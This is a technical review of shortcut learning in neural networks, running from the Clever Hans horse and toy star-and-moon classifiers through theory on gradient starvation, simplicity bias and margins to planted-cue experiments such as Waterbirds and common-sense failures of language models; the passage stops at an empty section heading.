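# Shortcut learning and common-sense failures in deep neural networks: how they are diagnosed and what they mean for replacing hand-written software

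## What shortcuts and common-sense failures are

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings. A training procedure adjusts these settings until the program's outputs match a collection of examples, and nobody writes down how the program should reach its answers. Shortcut learning occurs when the network relies on a cue its designers did not intend it to use. Such a network scores well on examples like those in its training data but fails when the cue is absent or misleading. Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, also get everyday situations wrong in ways that almost no adult would. Some of these mistakes also come from shortcuts, and some may come from gaps in knowledge.

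### The horse that read its questioners

Animal psychologists encountered the problem first. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that tapped out the answers to sums, read numerals and named dates. A commission of experts looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. *Clever Hans* (1911), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that settled the matter.

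Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner could see the numeral on the card, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see it. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer.

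Tests with large blinders showed that the horse, Hans, needed to see the questioner. He answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when the questioner was certainly out of sight, and 89% of 56 when the questioner was in view. Hans wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort cannot explain the failures.

Pfungst then found the cue by close observation. After setting a problem, a questioner would lean forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans would start tapping. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head would jerk very slightly upward, and Hans would stop. Pfungst tested this by giving the signals deliberately. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Machine-learning researchers now speak of a Clever Hans effect when a model gives a right answer by using an unintended cue.

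### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a very small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer indicated which object was shown, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. It had learned to classify the pictures by position, although people shown the same pictures would go by shape.

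The two tests in this experiment have standard names. An i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test uses new examples from the same distribution as the training data, usually obtained by splitting one collection at random. An o.o.d. ("out of distribution") test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data.

Geirhos and colleagues arrange all possible decision rules in four sets, each inside the one before:

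- All decision rules, meaning every way of assigning an answer to a picture. Most are useless. "Star whenever a pixel is white" calls every picture a star.
- Rules that solve the training data. Some of them merely fit peculiarities of those particular pictures and break down on new ones, which is overfitting.
- Rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. Shortcuts belong here.
- The intended solution, which is the rule the designers wanted. It relies on core features, in this case shape, and it survives o.o.d. tests as well.

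At least three rules pass the i.i.d. test in the toy problem. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so a network could tell them apart by counting white pixels. The table below shows how each rule would fare.

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout (i.i.d.) | Objects moved (o.o.d.) | Objects resized (o.o.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
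| Memorise each training picture | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by position | works | works | fails | works |
| Count white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works | works |

A test with the objects moved exposes a network that relies on position, but not one that counts pixels. Passing an o.o.d. test therefore rules out only the shortcuts that the test disrupts. The table also illustrates underspecification, in which many models score equally on the i.i.d. test but behave differently elsewhere. Nothing in the training pictures favours shape over position, so what a network learns depends on other factors, including its design and the tendency of training to settle on whatever is easiest to learn. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned to rely on position here, because its design treats all positions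 in an image alike.

A programmer could write the intended rule for recognising a star by hand, but doing so for a cow is much harder. Geirhos and colleagues hold that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, so people resort to learning from examples. A learned component is a part of a software system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than a programmer's instructions. An engineer who replaces hand-written code with one exchanges a rule that colleagues can read for one that they have to work out from tests and inspection.

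### Why a shortcut presupposes an intention

Spurious correlations and shortcuts are different things, though writers often use the terms interchangeably. A spurious correlation is a property of the data, a link between a cue and the label (the right answer attached to each example) that holds in the data but not in the task. A shortcut is a decision rule in the model that works on data like the training data but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work.

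*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, makes the same division formally. It counts an input feature as relevant if it bears on solving the task in the intended way. A correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. The background is spurious if the designers want the model to recognise the bird, but if they want it to classify by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's plumage is spurious. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the designers' purpose, even when the photographs and the model stay the same.

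The survey distinguishes "world-induced" spurious correlations from "sampling-induced" ones. The correlation between waterbirds and water is world-induced, because waterbirds spend more time near water. If every waterbird picture happened to carry a photographer's signature, that correlation would be sampling-induced, because it would come from how the data was gathered. Better data collection can remove the signature correlation, but even a larger, unbiased sample of wild birds will still show a correlation between waterbirds and water.

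Some definitions try to manage without anyone's purpose. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) calls a correlation spurious when people do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) turns a similar idea into mathematics. It splits the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part and imposes two conditions on the label $y$:

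$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means independence. During training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part gives, but during deployment it adds no such information. Shortcut learning means that a model relies on the spurious part.

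This definition is precise, but it can miss shortcuts. When the core feature fully determines the label, as shape does for stars and moons, position can add no information once the shape is known. Position would then not count as a spurious feature, even though the network plainly relied on it. The definition also still depends on a human choice, because someone has to decide which deployment counts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. For most purposes, the wording above, which refers openly to an intended rule, is enough.

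### Cows, camels and the worst group

*Invariant Risk Minimization* uses a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Suppose a collection has 500 cows and 500 camels, with 475 of the cows on grass and 475 of the camels on sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 950 of the 1,000 pictures right, or 95%, without using any information about the animal. It gets all 50 exceptions wrong (25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass). A fresh i.i.d. sample would contain about the same share of exceptions, so testing on it would again give a score near 95% and would not expose the shortcut.

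Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure. It is the lowest accuracy a model gets on any group of test pictures, when the pictures are grouped by label and cue. The grass rule scores 100% on cows on grass and camels on sand but 0% on the other two groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A second model that went by the animal's body and got 92% right in every group would have a worst-group accuracy of 92%. Its i.i.d. accuracy would still be three points lower than the grass rule's, so a team that chose between them by i.i.d. accuracy would pick the wrong model. The drawback of worst-group accuracy is that someone must already suspect that the model relies on the background, and must record the background of each test picture.

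The grass rule's accuracy equals the share $p$ of pictures in which background and animal agree. That is 95% in the original collection, 50% where both animals stand on grass and sand equally often, and 5% where the usual pattern is reversed. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) similarly states that models that rely on shortcuts can be accurate on average yet do no better than guessing on data where the correlation is absent or reversed.

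*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) presents a purely numerical version of the problem. Background and animal agree with probability 95%, 97% and 99% in three training environments, and the numbers that encode the animal are a hundred times smaller than those that encode the background. The slight variation in these probabilities is the only sign in the training data that the background is a less stable guide than the animal.

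### Common-sense failures and hidden constraints

A common-sense failure is a wrong answer to a question that ordinary adults answer easily from everyday knowledge. Many such questions depend on a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that decides the right answer. Suppose somebody asks whether to carry a couch alone to a flat two streets away or hire a van. The short distance favours carrying it, but a couch is too heavy for that, a fact the person has no reason to mention. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures as cases where an obvious cue overrides an unstated condition of feasibility. The best-known example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

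A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one relevant fact, so that the right answer changes and little else does. *The Model Says Walk* includes a pair that replaces a couch with a lamp, which makes carrying the sensible choice. The lamp is useful because a model may answer "hire a van" for the couch either because it takes the weight into account or because it defaults to the cautious option whenever something has to move. A model with that default also recommends a van for the lamp, which shows that its correct answer about the couch is a Clever Hans effect.

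When a model gets the couch wrong, it may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but follow a surface cue anyway. The second kind of failure is a shortcut, because the rule "it isn't far, so carry it" works for most objects but not for couches. Recent experiments lean towards the second explanation. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave language models impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added figures that invite a calculation. When the researchers later asked about the obstacle without the distracting task, the models could often state the relevant fact. But this follow-up concerned cases in which a model had recognised the obstacle and complied regardless, so it is weaker evidence about cases in which the obstacle never came up.

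Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, examined the internal states of two models whose weights are public. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal state whether the hidden constraint applied, with 94.5% accuracy for one model and 88% for the other. The researchers then copied in the internal state that arises when the prompt states the constraint explicitly. This moved the first model's answer strongly towards the correct one and left the second model's almost unchanged. They conclude that the models contain the knowledge but fail to use it in the decision. That may be right, but the two versions of each question also differ in wording, and the classifier could be detecting that difference rather than any grasp of what the constraint implies. Missing knowledge could still be the cause of any particular failure until someone tests for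 it.

### What a full diagnosis must show

Showing that a model has a harmful shortcut requires separate evidence that a cue is available in the data, that the model uses it, and that this use causes errors when the cue no longer predicts the correct answer.

A shortcut's availability can be measured by counting how often an attribute and a label occur together. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, treats an attribute as a data artifact if the probability of a label given that attribute differs from the label's overall probability. In the cow-and-camel collection, half of all pictures show cows, but 95% of the pictures with grass do, so grass is an artifact by this definition. The counting is much harder for a language model because its training text is enormous and often not public.

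A model does not necessarily use every cue available to it. *UNMASK* separates the attributes that correlate with a label from the subset that the model exploits. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), researchers planted five spurious correlations in sound recordings, and the classifiers learned only four of them as shortcuts. Showing that a model uses a cue therefore requires evidence from the model itself. Researchers can remove the cue and check whether the answer changes, or they can use an attribution map, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output and is displayed as a heatmap when the input is an image.

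Using a shortcut does not always cause errors. A model that relies on grass to identify a cow only when the animal is blurred may still recognise a clear cow on a beach. If a model does fail on cows on beaches, its reliance on grass is not necessarily the cause, since beach photographs may also differ in glare or camera angle.

Pfungst covered all three points. He saw the head movement accompany the correct answers, he found that Hans stopped answering correctly when he could not see it, and he produced wrong answers at will by giving the signal at the wrong moment. In his first attempt to block the horse's view, the blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials he could not tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see the questioner, so Hans appeared not to need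 visual signs.

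## Theory: why training settles on a shortcut

Networks often end up relying on the grass rule, even though it gets 5 pictures in 100 wrong and a rule based on the animal's body could get all of them right. This is surprising because training rewards right answers. Theorists have worked out several reasons for it, mostly in models small enough to solve on paper.

One reason a model uses the background is that the core feature can be unreliable. If some animals are blurred or half hidden, the background adds information, and the most accurate rule uses both. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a result of this kind. It measures reliance on the background by giving the model an input with the original background but an unrelated object, and computing how far the output still varies with the original label. This reliance trades off against error on data like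 the training data, so using the background can improve an i.i.d. score.

That explanation is incomplete. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) point out in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that networks also rely on backgrounds when the object's shape fully determines the label.

### Loss and gradient descent

Training needs a number for how wrong the network is, and the usual choice for classification is the cross-entropy loss. Code the two labels as $y=+1$ (cow) and $y=-1$ (camel), and let the network output a score $s$, positive for cow and negative for camel. The network's probability for the right label is then $1/(1+e^{-ys})$, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

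$$\ell = \ln\left(1+e^{-ys}\right).$$

A score of 0 means even odds and gives a loss of 0.69. At a score of 3, the loss is 3.05 if the answer is wrong and only 0.05 if it is right. The loss never reaches zero, so a network that already gets every example right can still lower it by making its scores larger.

Gradient descent lowers the average loss by repeatedly adjusting the network's weights (its adjustable numbers). At each step, it calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

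This training procedure does not take into account how the network reached its answer. Geirhos and colleagues trace many shortcuts to this kind of learning, in which the network can use any feature that separates the classes and has no information about what a typical cow looks like.

### The first step favours the shortcut

Take a model with two inputs and two weights, whose score is $s = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$. The core feature $x_c$ is $+1$ for every cow and $-1$ for every camel. The shortcut $x_s$ is $+5$ or $-5$ and agrees with the label in 95 of 100 training examples. Its larger size stands for a prominent cue, such as a green field that fills most of a photograph. For this model, one step of gradient descent is

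$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} q_i\, y_i x_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{y_i s_i}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $q_i$ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label for example $i$. Examples that the model already gets right with confidence have a small $q$ and hardly move the weights.

1. Both weights start at zero, so every score is 0 and every $q$ is ½.
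2. For the core feature, $yx_c$ is 1 in all 100 examples. Its weight becomes $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\times 1$.
3. For the shortcut, $yx_s$ is $+5$ in 95 examples and $-5$ in the other 5, which averages $0.95\times5-0.05\times5=4.5$. Its weight becomes $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\times 4.5$, or 4.5 times the core's.
4. The score multiplies each weight by its feature. The core contributes $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\times1$ and the shortcut $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\times4.5\times5$, which is 22.5 times as much.
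5. For a cow on sand the two contributions have opposite signs, and the total is $\tfrac{\eta}{2}(1-22.5)$. The model calls it a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues analyse the same two-feature model in general form. If the shortcut has size $B$ and agrees with the label with probability $p$, the first training step changes the shortcut's weight in proportion to $(2p-1)B$. After that step, the model misclassifies the exceptions whenever $(2p-1)B^2$ is greater than 1. With $B=5$ this happens for any $p$ above 0.52, so a shortcut that agrees with the label only slightly more often than chance would still dominate the first step.

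The two factors in that product correspond to Hermann and colleagues' distinction between a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. Here the core feature is perfectly predictive but not very available, while the shortcut is slightly less predictive and much more available. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Hermann and colleagues showed that models often rely on shortcuts at initialisation, but they did not follow what happens afterwards.

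### Why the core feature catches up slowly

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers $q$ from 0.5 to 0.24 for the 95 ordinary examples and raises it to 0.75 for the 5 exceptions. Each exception now moves the weights about three times as much as an ordinary example, but ordinary examples outnumber exceptions 19 to 1. This slows learning of the core feature most, because it could have learned from all 100 examples, but the shortcut has already shrunk the updates from 95 of them. After five steps, the core feature's weight is 0.13, compared with 0.24 if the data had contained no shortcut.

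This effect is gradient starvation, a name from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes frequent features depriving rarer ones of the gradient they need. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives it a general definition. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger lowers the network's response to $j$ at the end of training:

$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)}<0,$$

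where $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. The paper proves that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the two are slightly coupled, meaning that individual examples contain some of both. The proof assumes two classes, cross-entropy with a small penalty on large weights, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

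In an experiment from the same paper, a small change in the data made a network ignore one of its two inputs. The network, which had 500 hidden units, learned to separate two curved clouds of points in the plane. When the clouds overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the clouds were just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, it ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary. The paper adds that starvation can be useful, since ignoring weaker features prevents overfitting when the dominant feature stays reliable.

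In the worked example, the core feature eventually overtakes the shortcut. The shortcut's weight stops growing once the $q$ of an exception is 19 times that of an ordinary example, and from then on mainly the core's weight grows. The model classifies the exceptions correctly once the core's weight exceeds five times the shortcut's, which takes more than 200 steps. After that, the shortcut's contribution to the score falls towards a constant, $\tfrac12\ln 19$ or about 1.5, while the core's contribution grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Getting the shortcut's contribution down to a tenth of the core's would take more than 50 million steps. A model whose training stopped at a realistic point would correctly classify a cow on ordinary sand, but a sufficiently vivid desert could still make it answer "camel".

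Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this slowness is general for linear classifiers on tasks where unlimited training would remove the shortcut. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core's shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and more slowly the closer $p$ is to 1. They call the cause a statistical skew. To isolate it in real networks, they built a balanced image collection and then copied the pictures in which cue and label agreed until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. The copies added no new images, so only the proportions changed. Networks trained on the copied collection performed worse when the cue changed than networks trained on the balanced one.

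### Simplicity bias

A cue's availability can depend on the shape of the rule needed to use it, as well as on the cue's size. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best use of a feature. If all positive examples lie to the right of a point and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If positives and negatives alternate in seven bands, the boundary needs six.

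In their most telling experiment, Shah and colleagues combined one simple feature that was right 95% of the time with many seven-band features, each sufficient for 100% accuracy. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data from the same distribution. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%, so the complex features were learnable. The bias toward the simple feature therefore lowered accuracy by about five points even without a change in distribution. A search over training settings did not remove the bias, though Shah and colleagues note that some untested setting might.

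They also prove a theorem for a network with one hidden layer. The data has one simple feature and one three-band feature, either of which is enough to predict the label, and every other input is random noise. After a constant number of training steps, the network classifies new data almost perfectly, and its weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the three-band feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs.

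Measuring a feature's simplicity by counting straight pieces works here because the features were built to fit that definition. The count does not clearly show whether grass in a photograph is simpler than a cow, though it plausibly is. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature and so relied on partly artificial data. They give a rigorous definition and establish the bias under it, again for networks with one hidden layer.

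### Margins and memorised exceptions

Convergence is slow in the two-feature model, but training for long enough would cure its reliance on the shortcut. When a linear model can fit all its training data, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss eventually approaches the maximum-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest squared norm (the sum of the squared weights) that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

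The constraints here are $w_c+5w_s\ge1$ for the ordinary examples and $w_c-5w_s\ge1$ for the exceptions. Adding them gives $w_c\ge1$, so the solution with the smallest weights is $w_c=1$ and $w_s=0$, which ignores the shortcut completely.

Real examples have more than two features. Every photograph contains incidental details, such as a particular twig or a speck on the lens, and a large network can use them to recognise that one photograph. We can model this by giving each of the 5 exceptions a private noise feature, equal to 10 in that example (with the sign of its label) and 0 everywhere else. The model can now rely on the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. A shortcut weight of 0.2 gives the ordinary examples a score of 1. It gives each exception a score of $-1$, which a weight of 0.2 on its private feature raises by 2 to $+1$. The squared norm is $0.2^2+5\times0.2^2=0.24$.

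| Solution | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Each private weight | Squared norm | New cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | right |
| Shortcut, exceptions memorised | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | wrong |
| Smallest norm possible | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.19 | wrong |

The maximum-margin solution is the mixture in the last row, and the shortcut still provides about four fifths of its score on an ordinary example. All three solutions fit the training data perfectly. A new cow on sand has none of the accidental features memorised in training, so the last two solutions misclassify it, and further training now moves the model towards a solution that makes this error. Giving the 95 ordinary examples private features as well changes little, with the core feature then contributing 0.18 to the score and the shortcut 0.71.

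The second solution has the smaller norm only when the exceptions are few and easy to memorise. Each exception adds 0.04 to its squared norm, so with more than 24 of them, relying on the core alone would give a smaller norm. If the private features had size 2 instead of 10, the second solution would have a squared norm of 5.04.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, prove a version of this argument. An overparameterised model is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. In their setting, the core feature is noisy, the shortcut is nearly noise-free, and many extra noise features let the model memorise individual examples. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the examples where the shortcut fails, while one that uses the core feature has to memorise the fixed fraction of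 all examples on which noise makes that feature misleading.

Their theorem applies when at most one example in 2,001 is an exception. A model with enough noise features then has an error of at least two thirds on its worst group, while a model without them can keep that error below one quarter if training gives the exceptions extra weight. The condition is extreme, but simulations with 3,000 examples showed the same pattern when 10% were exceptions. A small model had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%. For very large models, this error levelled off at around 55% even as their average error improved. Larger models no longer did worse on the worst group when the groups were equal in size. Giving exceptions more weight in the loss does not help a linear model that can fit every training example, because the maximum-margin solution is the same whatever the weighting.

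Sagawa and colleagues need a noisy core, and Nagarajan and colleagues show that a perfect one can lose in the same way. They start from an observation about two standard image collections, which they do not try to explain. The more examples a linear classifier has to separate using the core features, the larger the weights it needs. Separating only the exceptions is therefore cheaper than separating everything, and the shortcut can take care of the rest. They call this a geometric skew. Let $r$ be the norm needed for the exceptions alone divided by the norm needed for all the examples. For a shortcut of size 1, its weight in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

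$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_s\;\le\;\frac1r-1.$$

If $r$ is 0.01, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. If $r$ is close to 1, as when exceptions are common, the weight must be close to 0. The theorem assumes that the core features determine the label and have the same distribution in training and testing. It also assumes that the shortcut takes two values and is independent of the core features given the label, and that the classifier receives the core features and the shortcut separately. Each assumption rules out another possible cause of failure, so the result shows that the skew alone can cause failure.

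*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) attributes shortcut learning to the preference for large margins. Its linear task, much like the example above, has a perfectly reliable core feature and a shortcut scaled up by a factor $B$. The trained model used the shortcut where it worked and overfitted the remaining examples. Its accuracy fell below 50% on test data that reversed the correlation between the shortcut and the label. The training loss had fallen to about one billionth, so the optimiser had not become stuck.

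This seems to contradict the work on simplicity bias and gradient starvation, in which networks learn a boundary too close to the data and would need the neglected feature to get a larger margin. The two groups of papers define margin differently. One uses the distance from the examples to the boundary, and the other uses the size of the model's score relative to the size of its weights. These definitions are equivalent in a linear model but can differ in a network with hidden layers, so a fix that increases one kind of margin may leave the other unchanged.

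### Random batches and the evolutionary account

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models how the competition develops during training by treating each training example as a player with two strategies. A player can push the weights towards a part of the network that detects the core feature or towards a part that detects the shortcut. Its payoff is the drop in its loss. The more successful strategy spreads, and a few players switch at random.

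The theory predicts that all players end up with the shortcut strategy when every training step uses the whole training set. When each step uses a small random batch instead, it predicts that they all end up with the core strategy, provided the training set is large enough and the payoffs meet further conditions. It also predicts that noise in the data strengthens the shortcut and that randomness in the steps weakens it.

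Its main test used handwritten digits in two colours, with colour matching the label 90% of the time. Colour accounted for 25% of the variation in the raw pixels and digit class for 17%, which fits the claim that networks first learn whatever varies most. Training on the whole set at once gave 97.10% accuracy on an i.i.d. test, and training in batches of 128 gave 98.06%. The internal gradients grouped the pictures by colour when the network trained on the whole set at once, and by digit class when it trained in batches.

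A gap of one point on an i.i.d. test is modest support for the theory, since relying on a shortcut barely lowers the score on such a test. The theory also assumes that the network already has separate parts for the two features and that each example has exactly one feature of each kind. Small batches are the norm in practice, yet networks trained with them still learn shortcuts, as those of Shah and colleagues did under stochastic gradient descent. Random batches may favour the core feature, but other influences on training can evidently outweigh that effect.

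### Which cue a particular model uses

According to these results, a shortcut is likely when the cue is strong or simple, exceptions are rare, and the model can memorise them. The results do not establish which cue a given large model has learned.

The theorems are hard to apply to real networks because every theorem starts from a list of features. The worked example gave both the shortcut's size and how often it agrees with the label. For a photograph, the relevant size is how strongly grass registers inside the network compared with the cow's body. That depends on features the network builds as it trains, but the proof in *Gradient Starvation* treats features as fixed from the start. For a language model, nobody has a list of the possible cues. The memorisation results also carry over poorly, because they concern models that fit every training example. A model trained to predict ordinary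 text cannot do that when the same words have many possible continuations.

Finding a shortcut does not show what caused it, since starvation, simplicity bias and both kinds of skew can all make a network rely on grass. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that even the simplest tasks have no single mechanism of failure, and they leave open whether one remedy could address all the mechanisms. Only tests on a particular language model can settle whether it bases its decision about the couch on weight or distance.

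## Controlled experiments: planted cues and cues in conflict

A controlled experiment can show that a network relies on a cue, because the experimenter decides how often the cue and the label occur together. Researchers plant a cue in the training data, train a network, and then test it on data where the cue carries no information about the label. They train a comparison network the same way but without the planted link, so a consistent difference between the two comes from the link. Because training takes a lot of computation, researchers often test an already trained network instead, using inputs whose cues conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. This test works on almost any model, but it only shows which cue prevails in such unusual inputs.

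### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds, a standard dataset for studying planted cues, uses the earlier example of birds and backgrounds. In its training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, trained classifiers on smaller and smaller random samples of this collection. Average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. They also trained classifiers on a tenth of the pictures, selected by various rules for finding informative examples. Classifiers with similar average accuracy differed widely in worst-group accuracy. Across ten collections, some rules that kept difficult examples weakened the correlation between cue and label, but this did not reliably make the classifiers more robust. Other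 factors evidently also affect how a network handles the exceptions.

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) compared networks trained with and without a link between bird and background. The background was random in one training set, and in two others it matched the bird in 15 of every 16 pictures or 127 of every 128. They did the same with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, by blending a handwritten digit into one corner, with a different digit matched to each kind. All the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The test pictures always had random backgrounds or digits. The table gives the percentage of errors, averaged over five runs.

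| Network | Birds, random background | Birds, 15 in 16 matched | Birds, 127 in 128 matched | Objects, faint digit, 127 in 128 | Objects, bold digit, 127 in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 2.5 | 10.7 | 25.3 | 29.2 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 18.2 | 11.3 | 25.3 |
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 9.4 | 19.9 | 7.8 | 17.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8 | 3.7 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 11.6 |

On the objects, networks trained with random digits made between 1.8% and 7.2% errors.

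These averages understate how often the models misclassify the exceptions. About half of the test birds appear against the wrong background, so if nearly all the additional errors fall on them, ResNet-18 misclassifies roughly a third of those birds. ConvNeXt-T, the newest of the four designs, made the fewest errors, but its error rate on birds still rose more than tenfold.

The digits separate a cue's reliability from its visibility. Faint and bold digits agreed with the label equally often, but the bold ones roughly doubled the errors, as the two-feature model would predict for a larger shortcut. The experiment also gives evidence about which cue a network picks when two are about equally valid. When the digit matched the label in nearly every training picture, VGG-11 relied on it so heavily that it got more than half of the test pictures wrong.

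### Where in the network the shortcut sits

Tsoy and Konstantinov say that earlier work on cue choice, such as that of Scimeca and colleagues, looked only at the accuracy of the whole model. To find out which layers cause the harm, they split each network into six blocks and trained some on pictures with the planted link and the others on clean pictures.

Let $E_{ab}$ be the error on clean test pictures when the early blocks learned from data $a$ and the late blocks from data $b$, with $s$ for skewed (containing the link) and $c$ for clean. The total harm is $E_{ss}-E_{cc}$. The early blocks contribute to it in two ways:

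$$\text{encoding}=E_{ss}-E_{cs},\qquad \text{forgetting}=E_{sc}-E_{cc}.$$

Encoding is the extra error that early blocks trained on skewed data cause by making the shortcut easier to use. It occurs when the late blocks also learn from skewed data. Forgetting is the error that remains even when the late blocks learn from clean data, because the early blocks no longer supply enough of the core feature.

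Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the mixed network and the original side by side, so that neighbouring blocks could adapt to each other. They then moved the boundary between early and late blocks one block at a time, measuring how much each added block contributed. The table shows these contributions for ResNet-18 as percentages of the total harm when the link held in 127 of 128 pictures. The third cue is gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the researchers tied gender to hair colour and the network had to recognise blond hair.

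| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, bold digit | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, background | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Encoding, gender | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting, bold digit | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, background | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
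| Forgetting, gender | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious cue and deep layers mostly lose the core feature. "Shallow" is a loose description, since the second and third blocks of DeiT-Ti did about 80% of the encoding for digits, but the fifth block did most of the encoding for gender in all four networks. The evidence is firmer that encoding happens in earlier layers than forgetting.

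The last block is a single linear layer that turns the network's features into an answer. It accounts for 67% of the forgetting for birds, so a ResNet-18 with five skewed blocks and a clean last layer would have an error rate of about 7.5%, compared with 18.2% for the fully skewed network. The features therefore still contain much of the information about the bird, but the last layer doesn't use it. Last-layer retraining, a common repair, relies on this remaining information.

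When Tsoy and Konstantinov tested blocks one at a time, no single block accounted for all the harm. The blocks that mattered for encoding also varied with the cue and the architecture, so the researchers doubt that repairing particular layers will work in general.

### A cat with elephant skin

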